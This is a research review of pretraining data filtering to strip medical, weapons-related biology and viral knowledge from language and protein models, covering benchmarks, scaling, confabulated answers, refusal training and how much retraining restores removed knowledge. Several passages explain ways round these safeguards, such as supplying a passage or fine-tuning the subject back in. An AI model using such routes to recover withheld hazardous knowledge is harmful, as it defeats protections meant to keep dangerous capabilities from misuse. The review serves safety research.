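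If the amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters, compared with about 330 million for document filtering. But the smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters and, by the same rule, used about 1/870 of the largest model's compute. Unless the team also measured smaller unfiltered models, it had to extend the line well past its last point to reach 1/7,000, so it is safer to read the slowdown as "thousands" than as 7,000.

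The loss test is also hard to interpret because both kinds of token filtering switch off training on exactly the words the model must predict in it. A filtered model would do badly even if it had somehow learned a good deal of medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem, and therefore added exams and free-answer questions for the largest models. The exam results confirm that the knowledge is missing, but not the size of the difference between the two filters, because both filtered models already score close to the floor.

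### Damage to neighbouring subjects

In all three experiments, the losses are concentrated in the removed subject. Whatever else the models lost was small by comparison, and most of what the teams could detect was in the subjects next door:

| What the filter removed | The subject itself | Nearest kept subjects | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related text, at the chosen threshold | Relative score 0.67 | Chemistry and biology: no significant drop | Prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge: no significant drop |
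| Weapons-related biology, blocklist throughout | Relative score 0.58 with options shown, about 0 with them hidden | School and college biology: minor change | MMLU as a whole: relative score 0.91 |
| Medicine, by token | Near chance on two exams | Biology: slightly lower | Other science and non-science: no change |

Chen and colleagues' experiments give the clearest evidence of the order in which subjects lose performance, because they tried many thresholds. When the filter became too aggressive, the main losses were on the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, so the team used those questions to choose between filters. Filtering lowered mathematics scores at some thresholds and raised them at others. This is most likely noise, because weapons documents have no obvious connection with school mathematics and a real effect would probably not change direction as the threshold moved. Swings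 this large could also hide a real loss of similar size in the other results.

When medicine is removed, the effect on biology depends on the measure. Rathi and Radford report no noticeable degradation on the kept subjects in their text, but their caption to the same results says token filtering slightly reduced biology performance. If both descriptions are accurate, the difference in exam scores must be small. Loss is a more sensitive measure, and Glarou and Jaggi found that it increased most in medicine, less in biology, and least in general subjects. The damage therefore probably shrinks as subjects become less related to medicine, quickly enough that multiple-choice tests detect it only in medicine and perhaps biology.

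O'Brien and colleagues report MMLU scores separately for harmless biology and for everything outside biology, which would be the ideal comparison, but only as bars in a chart. They describe the effects on general capabilities as minor. When the blocklist was used throughout training, the overall MMLU score fell by 1.71 points, from 44.92% to 43.21%. The team counts four of the 57 topics as biology or close to it. If all topics counted equally, those four would have had to fall by 24 points each to produce the whole drop, which would have taken most of them down to chance. It is much more likely that the other 53 topics account for some of the drop, unless it is partly noise.

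Medicine is a plausible place to look for a loss that the average could hide. O'Brien and colleagues class 53 topics as outside biology, including anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine. Rathi and Radford would count all four as part of the subject they removed. A blocklist that contains "hematopoiesis", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "microcephaly" will delete a lot of ordinary medical writing. If the four medical topics each lost 10 points, the average over all 53 would fall by only about 0.75 points.

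Most of the drop in MMLU seems to have come from harmless scientific text that the blocklist removed by accident, so a more precise filter could avoid it. In the table of four filtered models, the second and third had the same filter for the first 500 billion tokens and differ only in the last 50 billion. In that last stage, the blocklist removed 9.36% of documents, while the two-step filter removed 4.96% and included documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. That change raised MMLU to 44.82%, almost the unfiltered score, while weapons-related knowledge stayed low. In the other pair, the model with the two-step filter in the last stage also scored higher on MMLU, but by only 0.75 points.

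### How far "no degradation" can be trusted

O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". A loss would go unobserved if the tests were too noisy to detect it or if none of them measured it.

The paper lists the unfiltered model's MMLU score as 44.92% in one place and 45.70% in another, which gives an idea of the noise. By the second figure, the milder filter did lower the score by about a point, or roughly 5% of the model's margin over guessing. Scores on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, vary much more. In one set of results, filtering appears to raise the score by seven points, from 47.08% to 54.05%. In another, the unfiltered model scores 51.87%, and the gain shrinks to about two points. Removing virology text should not make a model better at finishing stories. Because the same model's score differs by almost five points between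 two tables, a change of one or two points in either direction means little.

Whether a result counts as "no significant drop", as Chen and colleagues put it, also depends on the length of the test. For two models that each score about 40% on 750 four-option questions, the choice of questions alone gives the difference between their scores a margin of error of about five points if their errors are independent, and somewhat less if they tend to miss the same questions. Since both models score only 15 points above guessing, a filter could remove nearly a third of the ability without producing a significant result. That is almost as large as the loss of a third that Chen and colleagues report for the harmful subject. Their real margins may well be smaller, since the one they give for WMDP is only ±0.4 points.

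The larger problem is that the study's general benchmarks don't cover everything the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues examined random samples of the text their filter had deleted from the last stage of training. Most of it came from scientific papers, many of them biomedical, but the samples also included a news report on oil prices that mentioned a new Covid variant, an article about a college basketball tournament called off in March 2020, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The team lists non-technical writing about the pandemic as a common source of mistakes. A model trained on the filtered data could easily know less about the economy, sport and politics of 2020 and 2021 than the same model trained on unfiltered data. The general benchmarks would not detect this gap, because three of them test everyday reasoning and reading, and MMLU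 mostly tests textbook subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues make much the same point. They warn that removing so much text may affect a model "in unpredictable ways beyond the scope of standard benchmarks", though they regard better classification as a solvable engineering problem. In their summary, they also say they were surprised by how little performance dropped after they filtered out around a tenth of the training text, much of it harmless. This persuaded them that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much. The two positions are compatible if the losses are real but thinly spread. Such losses probably matter little for general use, but someone who needs the model for work on pandemic-era labour markets should test it first.

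Another objection is that the replacement text gave the filtered models extra practice on everything else, which may have offset some of the damage. Matching the amount of training text was still the right choice for measuring the effect of the missing subject, and the comparison is realistic for a developer with plenty of spare text, who would get the same benefit. A developer who has already used all the good text available would have to repeat some of it or train on less, and might see a larger loss of capability.

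*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026) finds that large models benefit from data that developers would class as poor. If the same is true of the harmless text that a subject filter removes, such as the oil report and the basketball article, then results from small models understate how much capability a larger model would lose, because a small model couldn't have made much use of that text anyway.

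There are two replies to this finding. First, it concerns poor data, whereas a subject filter selects by topic and can remove only a small share of the text. At its ordinary threshold, O'Brien and colleagues' filter deleted under 1% of the web documents. Second, Rathi and Radford expect large models to need fewer examples of anything, so that such a model can learn the kept subjects from the remaining text even after a very aggressive filter. Both effects could be real, since a large model might lose more from each deleted page but still recover general skills from other pages. It would then mainly lack scattered facts. No experiment so far has trained a filtered model large enough to test this.

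### When the filter mislabels text

All these filters make mistakes, and Rathi and Radford measured how much the mistakes matter by adding more. Their best classifier disagrees with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped a random share of its decisions, from medical to non-medical and the reverse, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. Flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19%, because it spoils a tenth of the correct labels while repairing a tenth of the wrong ones:

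0.89 × 0.10 + 0.11 × 0.90 = 0.188

A small increase in labeling errors, which let some medical text through, made an accurate filter much less effective but could make little difference to a filter that was already poor. This fits the earlier evidence on rare facts, where the first documents on a topic teach a model more than later ones do.

The proposed remedy is to lower the filter's threshold until it catches nearly all the medical text, and accept the loss of much harmless text. Larger models trained on these heavily filtered corpora came closer to the goal of being poor at medicine and good at everything else. But at any given size, aggressive filtering made the models worse across the board, so the remedy suits developers with spare compute.

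A classifier's test scores can also be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting weapons text, using test documents written by a language model. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, just ahead of a small fine-tuned model at 0.94. But when they added a prompted stage to the small model's filter, weapons knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. Rathi and Radford, who tested their classifiers on real web pages, did find that better classifiers made better filters.

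For some subjects, good labels for individual words may be impossible to get. Rathi and Radford therefore tried training the token classifier with much cruder labels, giving every word the label of its sentence or document. The resulting filters were only a little worse, although they fell further behind as the models grew. In another test, they trained a large classifier on the output of a small, poor one. This produced a token classifier that was better than the small one, but a document classifier that was worse. A document gets only one label, so an error there affects every word in it, whereas errors on single words are more likely to average out.

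In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues assume that some labels will always be wrong. Their method keeps text on the removed subject in the training data but reserves part of the network for it. Text labelled as that subject can change only the reserved parameters, which the developer deletes after training. The hope is that what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject will end up there as well. If the subject is biology, for example, the reserved part begins to specialise in it and then contributes most to predicting any biology passage, labelled or not. Most of what the model learns from the passage is therefore stored in the reserved part. When a filter misses a page, by contrast, the whole network is trained on it.

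They tried this by removing one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. In both cases, they report a better balance between forgetting the removed subject and keeping everything else than data filtering achieved when some of the labels were wrong. A language is very different from a set of virology facts, so the result suggests that localisation isn't limited to scattered facts. Both tests used small models, though, and it isn't yet known whether a subject would stay within its allotted part of a large network.

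### Whether the gap grows with the model

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, within the range of sizes they tested. The compute slowdown on medicine rose steadily from the 61-million-parameter model to the largest, with both document and token filtering. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text with more compute, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widened.

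Of the two effects of size described earlier, the unfiltered model's growing knowledge therefore outweighed the filtered model's growing skill at using leftover material. Glarou and Jaggi's results cover part of the same range, with models of up to about a billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models, but all of them had 6.9 billion parameters, so their results can't show a trend with size. Their paper lists scaling trends among the questions for future work.

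Rathi and Radford think the trend may reverse. In what they call U-shaped scaling, a sufficiently capable model would learn the removed subject from the few samples the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt, and the gap would start to close. They want the experiments extended beyond 7 billion parameters, a small size compared with the models that leading companies sell.

Corpus size is another reason for caution. A filter that misses 2% of the relevant documents lets through ten times as many when the corpus is ten times as large. Rathi and Radford's largest model probably trained on a few tens of billions of tokens, going by the usual rule of about 20 per parameter. If a filter left 50 pages about some procedure in a corpus of that size, it would leave well over 10,000 in a similar corpus of 10 trillion tokens. By the frequency counts of Kandpal and colleagues, that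 is enough for a large model to answer more than half of the questions on a fact, and the model trained on the larger corpus would also learn more from each page. To keep the number of leaked pages constant, the filter's miss rate would have to fall as fast as the corpus grew.

Even if the trend reverses, Rathi and Radford think filtering would still have some value. A model that has to work out the removed subject from fragments would need to write out much of its reasoning before answering. A separate program that watches for dangerous requests would then have far more text to check than it gets from a model that already knows the answer.

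## How a filtered model behaves inside the removed subject

A model trained without medical text will still answer medical questions. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on 460,000 sample conversations, so that they could chat, and then gave them questions that people often type into search engines about their health. One was how adults usually get botulism, a form of poisoning caused by a bacterial toxin. The answers depended heavily on how the team had filtered the training data:

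| Training data | Cause of botulism in the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* |
| Medical documents removed | Food poisoning from *Salmonella*, *Listeria* or fungal toxins |
| Medical words visible but not trained on | Bullying, peer pressure and social media |
| Medical words blanked out | Cell division |

Some of the bad answers were irrelevant. Asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the model trained with medical words blanked out wrote about therapy that helps people "overcome their symptoms and develop a healthier lifestyle". Others repeated the same word, like the one that called bone cysts a type of bacteria caused by "bacteria, bacteria, bacteria". Still others were fluent but false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

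The filtered models seem to have answered from whatever text the filter had kept. The team's definition of medicine excluded psychiatry, so text about therapy stayed in the training data. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant low temperature. The document-filtered model's answer was that a cold occurs below 4°C and Covid below 21°C. The paper includes every model's full answer for only five questions, so this pattern is a guess.

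In their fifteen answers to those five questions, the filtered models never indicated that they lacked the information. This is probably because chat training taught them to answer questions, and nothing in the filtering taught them which questions they couldn't answer.

### How bad the answers are

Rathi and Radford had a Claude model judge each answer on three yes-or-no criteria. An answer counted as coherent if it read as fluent English, even if it made no logical sense. It counted as relevant if it made any attempt to answer the question. It counted as correct if what it stated was true, whether or not it answered the question.

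The paper gives two sets of figures for the token-filtered models. According to the main text, they were 4 times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model and 10 times less correct. The caption to the same results gives a drop of 3 times for coherence and relevance, and up to 20 times for correctness. The "up to" may mean that the caption gives the result for the worse of the two token filters, but that wouldn't explain why its figure for coherence and relevance is smaller. The paper doesn't make clear which set is right. In both, correctness fell the most, and the document-filtered model did less badly than the token-filtered ones.

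The drop in coherence is surprising because all the models performed about equally well on general requests with no medical content. Performance on those requests fell very slightly with filtering, but that result comes from a single training run. A filtered model could answer an everyday request normally, then lose its grammar or repeat itself when asked about bone cysts.

A partial gap could be worse than a complete one for someone relying on the answers. Most readers would reject the claim that bullying causes botulism. But the document-filtered model described diabetic retinopathy as a rare condition, affecting about 1 in 1,000 people, in which the pancreas makes too little insulin. That is a garbled account of diabetes, and a reader who didn't already know the answer could easily accept it. A larger filtered model would presumably write more smoothly and so be more convincing when wrong,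 though nobody has run this test on one.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

Multiple-choice tests can't reveal any of this behaviour, because a model that has to pick A, B, C or D can't invent an explanation. They can also make a model seem to know more than it does, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP.

One question in that set asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses reproduce. The correct option is the longest and most technical of the four, so a test-taker could pick it without reading the question. O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models only the options, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. The highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cut-off of December 2023, three months before the benchmark came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

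The first of the team's stricter tests leaves out the questions that all three got right, which leaves 868. The second hides the options and adjusts each answer's probability for length so that short answers have no advantage. It excludes questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, which leaves 1,076.

The choice of test changes how models compare with each other as well as how high they score:

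| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions | 1,076 questions, options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, blocklist throughout | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

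Google's Gemma 3 4B beats the unfiltered model by nine points on the 868 questions, but the two score the same when the options are hidden. A lead that large should not vanish if both tests measured only knowledge of biology, so some of it probably comes from Gemma being better at comparing options. However, a low score with the options hidden doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. It may know a fact and still give the official answer a low probability because it would have worded it differently.

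A failed experiment in the same paper is another reason for caution. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a filtered model false biology would protect it better than filtering alone. They had a Claude model rewrite thousands of papers on weapons-related biology with incorrect details, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. The filtered models' scores often went up. The team suspects that text that only sounded like biology made the models better at exploiting the tests. The rewriting may also have left some true statements in the papers.

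The team found a similar split when it tampered with the models' internal activity during the test. The filtered models' scores rose when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden. The researchers think the tampering may have brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A developer who saw only the higher scores might conclude that the models still had the removed knowledge.

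### Answering from a supplied passage

The missing facts matter less if the model can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a Claude model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The model was told to write questions that experts could answer from memory and other people would find hard, but that anyone could answer easily with the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts but did well when given them.

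So these models lacked the facts but could still answer questions about the subject when given a passage to read. This agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' earlier finding that supplying the right paragraph removed the disadvantage on rare facts. But the test was easy by design, since the answer was always in a short passage and the model only had to find it. It doesn't show that a filtered model could combine several papers, notice an error in one of them, or plan an experiment.

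The result may also depend on how much the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrow part of biology and left most of the basic vocabulary, so their models could probably follow an abstract about viruses. Rathi and Radford's strictest filter blanked out nearly every medical word, and a model that has hardly ever received "catheter" as input may not understand a page about catheters. Rathi and Radford didn't run an open-book test, but their filtered models repeated medical words from a question and almost always used them wrongly, which suggests that filtering had also impaired their comprehension.

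The open-book result is a safety weakness, because anyone who can supply the right document can get around the filter. This matters less when the user could have found and read the document without the model's help. O'Brien and colleagues found that the weakness can be reduced by circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Filtered models with this extra training often failed to answer even when given the abstract. None of the defences held when the team both fine-tuned a model on the removed subject and gave it the passage.

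A company that runs its own model can benefit from the same property. The team suggests connecting a filtered model to a database on the removed subject for trusted users and withholding the database from everyone else. The same model could then serve both groups without retraining.

### Whether the knowledge is missing or only suppressed

A model may get a question wrong because it lacks the knowledge, or because something stops it from using knowledge it has. Test scores alone can't distinguish these cases, but further training can, because suppressed knowledge tends to come back quickly, while absent knowledge has to be learned.

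In the most telling test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the removed subject. An unfiltered model protected only by circuit breaking soon began answering the weapons-related questions again. General encyclopaedia text could hardly have taught it so much specialised virology so quickly, so the model must have already had the knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change, which is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge. This also matters in practice because companies routinely fine-tune models for harmless purposes.

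O'Brien and colleagues tested how deep the gap is by fine-tuning models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the model's parameters). The team estimated that the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times better than models with circuit breaking alone. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

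The researchers say that 10,000 training steps is not many. Those steps used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run several thousand. The researchers expect good training text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which contain only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

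Rathi and Radford measured the same thing differently. They counted how much medical text a model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison they took an unfiltered model and applied RMU, a standard unlearning method, which fine-tunes a finished model so that its internal activity on the unwanted subject becomes close to random. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed more text than the RMU model by these factors:

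| Filter | Text needed, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| Documents removed | 1.5 times |
| Medical words visible but not trained on | 3 times |
| Medical words blanked out | 13 times |

Before this retraining, the RMU model had the highest prediction loss on medical text, about three times that of the model trained with medical words blanked out. But its loss fell steeply within the first few steps of retraining, while the filtered models improved gradually. A model's initial loss is therefore a poor guide to how much it would have to relearn.

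The 1.5 for document filtering is far below the factor of ten or more that O'Brien and colleagues report, even though their filter also removes whole documents. One likely reason is that the filter O'Brien and colleagues used let very little through. Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance missed medical text against wrongly deleted text, and many of the documents it kept contained some medicine. The two teams also used different unlearning methods, and O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions while Rathi and Radford measured prediction of whole articles. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its style and vocabulary, without learning many of the facts an exam would ask for.

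Rathi and Radford found that, for all of these methods, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training compute. This share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so the advantage of filtering grew with model size over the range they tested. Even so, the figures for a 1.8-billion-parameter model may overstate how well a much larger filtered model would resist retraining.

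### How well late training replaces what was missing

These experiments measure how long it takes to restore a removed subject. A developer who wants to restore one, perhaps for a hospital, will also want to know how good the model can get at it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by a team at the data company DatologyAI, addresses a version of this question with specialised datasets in chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs.

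The team pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. One model in each comparison saw only general web text. Others saw the same kind of text with the specialised dataset mixed in as 0.1% to 5% of the tokens. The team then fine-tuned every model on the specialised dataset alone, for as many passes as continued to help. Each dataset holds only about 300 million tokens, so a 5% share means repeating it many times during pretraining:

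repetitions = (200 billion × 0.05) ÷ 300 million ≈ 33

Models that had met the subject early came out ahead in all three cases:

| Subject | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining text | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

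The third column shows how many times less pretraining text a model needed to match the best result of the model trained on the subject only in fine-tuning. The last column compares the early-exposure model with one three times its size that had no specialised pretraining. A figure above 100% means the smaller model did better.

The likely cause is overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and gets worse at new ones. During fine-tuning the model trains only on the specialised text, and after about five passes it starts to do worse on unseen text from the same subject. During pretraining the same text is spread thinly among general web pages, which keeps the model from memorising it. The music model that had already been trained on its dataset 33 times in pretraining overfitted less in fine-tuning than the model that had not been trained on it before.

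Models without early exposure also lost more general knowledge during late training. They had to change more, which made them worse at predicting ordinary web text. Mixing general text back in during fine-tuning is a common remedy, but the models with early exposure kept their advantage when the team tried it.

These results show a smaller problem than the title suggests. Fine-tuning alone worked fairly well, with a final loss within 2% of the alternative. Early exposure had a larger effect on test scores, adding up to 6 percentage points on a multiple-choice mathematics test and up to 4 on music theory. Small differences in loss can matter, as the earlier compute comparisons showed, but nothing here suggests that a model can never learn a subject missing from its pretraining.

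A deliberately filtered model might do worse than the models without early exposure in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*. Their web text was not filtered to exclude chemistry or mathematics, so they had probably trained on some of both. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* found that early exposure helped most with subjects that were scarce in the general text, and a developer who filters out a subject makes it as scarce as possible. A direct test would filter out a subject, restore it by fine-tuning, and compare the result with a model trained on the subject throughout.

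Rathi and Radford also found that the timing of filtering matters. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving medical text in the data at first and filtering it out later. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. What a model learns about a subject early evidently survives a long stretch of training without it, so a developer can't save money by filtering only the final stages.

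They also think a developer could train the removed subject back into a filtered model for trusted users at reasonable cost, without starting again, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early. If the DatologyAI results carry over, the restored model would be somewhat weaker in that subject than one trained on it from the start, and might become slightly worse in other subjects.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

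If a filtered model invents medical advice, the developer will probably want it to decline medical questions instead. This might not work, because recognising questions about a subject may require some knowledge of it.

Rathi and Radford first tested whether the filtered models could still recognize medical text. They trained a simple classifier to tell medical words from other words using each model's internal activity. The classifier worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the small difference shrank as the models grew. A model's internal activity can therefore contain a usable signal that a text is medical even when the model knows almost no medicine.

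They then fine-tuned the largest models to give a one-sentence refusal to health questions and a normal answer to general requests. On new questions of both kinds, the results varied with the filter:

- The model trained with medical words blanked out refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of general requests.
- The model that had seen medical words without training on them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and also left general requests alone.
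- The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse more of everything.

Doubling the refusal rate doesn't make refusals reliable. After a hypothetical rise from 20% to 40%, the model would still answer most questions, probably wrongly. The document-filtered model's problem may depend partly on the training set-up. When the team trained the models to produce a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence, that model refused few general requests, though it still did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

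Rathi and Radford think the blanked-out model learns to refuse so readily because it only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. That would be easier than recognising toxic text, which uses ordinary words in a hostile way, and may help explain why filtering out toxic text has made refusals harder to teach. The document-filtered model could have had trouble because the documents its filter kept still contained many medical words, making familiar and unfamiliar words harder to tell apart. If this explanation is right, a model trained to refuse this way might also refuse harmless questions about other topics it has rarely read about, such as an obscure sport. The general requests in the test were probably too ordinary to reveal this.

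If the same explanation is right, a filtered model should also be bad at telling one part of the removed subject from another, since all of it is equally unfamiliar. The team tested this in its smallest models, using papers on neurology and on infectious disease. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of the token-filtered models separated the two fields much less accurately than classifiers trained on that of the unfiltered or document-filtered models.

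A filtered model may be unable to tell the harmless parts of the removed subject from the dangerous ones. This matters little if the developer wants the model to refuse the whole subject, but more if the developer plans to supply passages on the harmless parts and have the model refuse the rest. A model that can't tell ordinary infections from dangerous pathogens, for example, may refuse both or answer both, so the developer would need a separate program to decide which requests to allow.

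## Released models and biological models with known omissions

Medical content is hard to filter out because it overlaps with non-medical text. Viral proteins are much easier to separate because public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so researchers can delete the viral entries without training a classifier. Models of biological sequences therefore offer a cleaner test of filtering, and developers have released some that were deliberately trained without viral data.

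A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model learns to predict these letters. ESM-2, a widely used family of such models, learns by filling in randomly hidden letters. This is possible because related proteins in different species share much of their sequence. The same predictions help researchers judge mutations. If the model gives the usual letter at some position a probability of 40% and a different letter 1%, natural selection has probably preserved the usual letter, and a mutation to the other is likely to harm the protein.

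### ESM-2 without viruses

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained ESM-2 models from scratch with and without viral proteins. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They used five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model for the same number of steps. Each of their four filters removes everything the narrower ones do:

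| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The last row shows that even this boundary is not perfectly sharp. For every viral protein in the corpus, the strictest filter removes more than four others because they closely resemble a viral protein. Some of the resemblance probably arises because some viruses insert their genes into a host's genome and others pick up genes from their hosts.

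The team ran three tests. The first measured loss on hidden letters in proteins that no model had trained on. The second compared the models' judgements of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the third, the team used the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds. These are the changes on viral proteins when the filter removed all viruses:

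| Parameters | Loss on hidden letters | Correlation with measured mutation effects | Precision on contacts, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | No material loss |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | No material loss |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | −1.58 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | −2.80 |

A rise of 0.173 in loss means the model typically gives the correct letter about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model does, since e^(−0.173) is 0.84. For mutations, the drop is statistically clear only in the two largest models, and it starts from a low level. On one held-out group of viral experiments, the largest model with the strictest filter had a correlation of 0.14, and the paper's figures imply about 0.26 for the unfiltered model.

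Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 at any model size. Maiwald and colleagues also tested for and ruled out a change larger than 0.02, which is stronger evidence than finding no significant drop. Contact prediction on these proteins improved by 0.6 to 0.7 points in the two largest models, but the team trained each model only once, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

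### Why the gap grew with size

As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones gained 0.196 in correlation on viral mutations. Those trained without viral data gained 0.071, or 36% as much, although the confidence interval runs from 13% to 60%. On non-viral mutations, both gained about 0.23. Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models improved more slowly with size in medicine, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

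None of these experiments shows the reversal that Rathi and Radford expect in very capable models, but the protein results suggest how it could happen. Removing similar proteins from other organisms made no detectable difference to the 8-million-parameter model's loss on viruses, but it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.086, on top of the existing increase of 0.173. So only the large model had been learning something about viruses from these similar proteins. A filter based on the organism's name leaves them in the training data, and they become more useful as models grow.

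The gap also widened during training. In the 650-million-parameter model with the strictest filter, the extra loss on a larger set of viral proteins rose from 0.058 at the first saved snapshot to 0.147 at the last. The team stopped after less than a third of the training that the original ESM-2 received, so a fully trained model would probably show a larger gap.

### Which viruses account for the loss

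The average over all viruses hides large differences. With 650 million parameters and no viruses in training, the extra loss was distributed like this:

| Viruses in the test | Extra loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Viruses that infect eukaryotes but not humans | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Human-infecting viruses not on official lists of dangerous pathogens | 0.361 | 81.6% |
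| Listed human pathogens, apart from influenza A | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 0.008 | 0.3% |

Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for most of the effect in the third row. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they account for about 77.5% of the total extra loss among families with at least 20 test sequences, though they made up less than 3% of the viral proteins removed. They are also the only family with a statistically clear drop in mutation prediction.

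Retroviruses stand out because the unfiltered models predict them far better than any other family, so their scores had the furthest to fall. Across families in the two largest model sizes, filtering tended to lower the score more where the unfiltered model did better. This is the same floor effect seen with the well-known facts in Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment. The small drop for influenza doesn't show that the filtered model still predicts it well, because the unfiltered model may not have predicted it well either. To prevent memorisation from inflating the scores, the team had deleted near-copies of the test proteins, and of another 917 influenza proteins, from every model's training data.

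The average extra loss also depends on the mix of proteins tested. The team sampled similar numbers of proteins from the first three groups in the table, but the first group makes up about 70% of the viral proteins in the corpus. Weighting the groups by their actual numbers would lower the average from 0.125 to at most about 0.07. Both averages are valid, but a developer worried about one particular virus can't rely on either.

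When Maiwald and colleagues removed only the virus families that infect humans, or only those that infect eukaryotes, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at the families removed. Performance also seemed to drop on some of the families they kept, but the largest of these drops were in families with few test sequences, where the estimates are least reliable. They conclude that their models needed data from a family to become good at it and did not readily generalise from other families.

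In the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of a mutant protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness, or roughly how well it does its job. All proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can learn about stability from non-viral proteins, but the traits that make a viral protein work well depend more on the virus. Language models show a similar difference between general skills and specific facts.

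### What Evo 2 and ESM3 leave out

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts DNA one letter at a time. It has versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters, and the larger one was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. When they tested the model, it predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly, and the probabilities it gave to proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the proteins' measured fitness. The developers took these results as a sign that the omission had worked as intended.

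The developers' two checks show that Evo 2 performs poorly on these viruses, but they don't compare it with a version trained on them. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of such models, nonetheless says that the omission weakened the model's performance on human viruses. That is plausible, but showing it would require the missing comparison.

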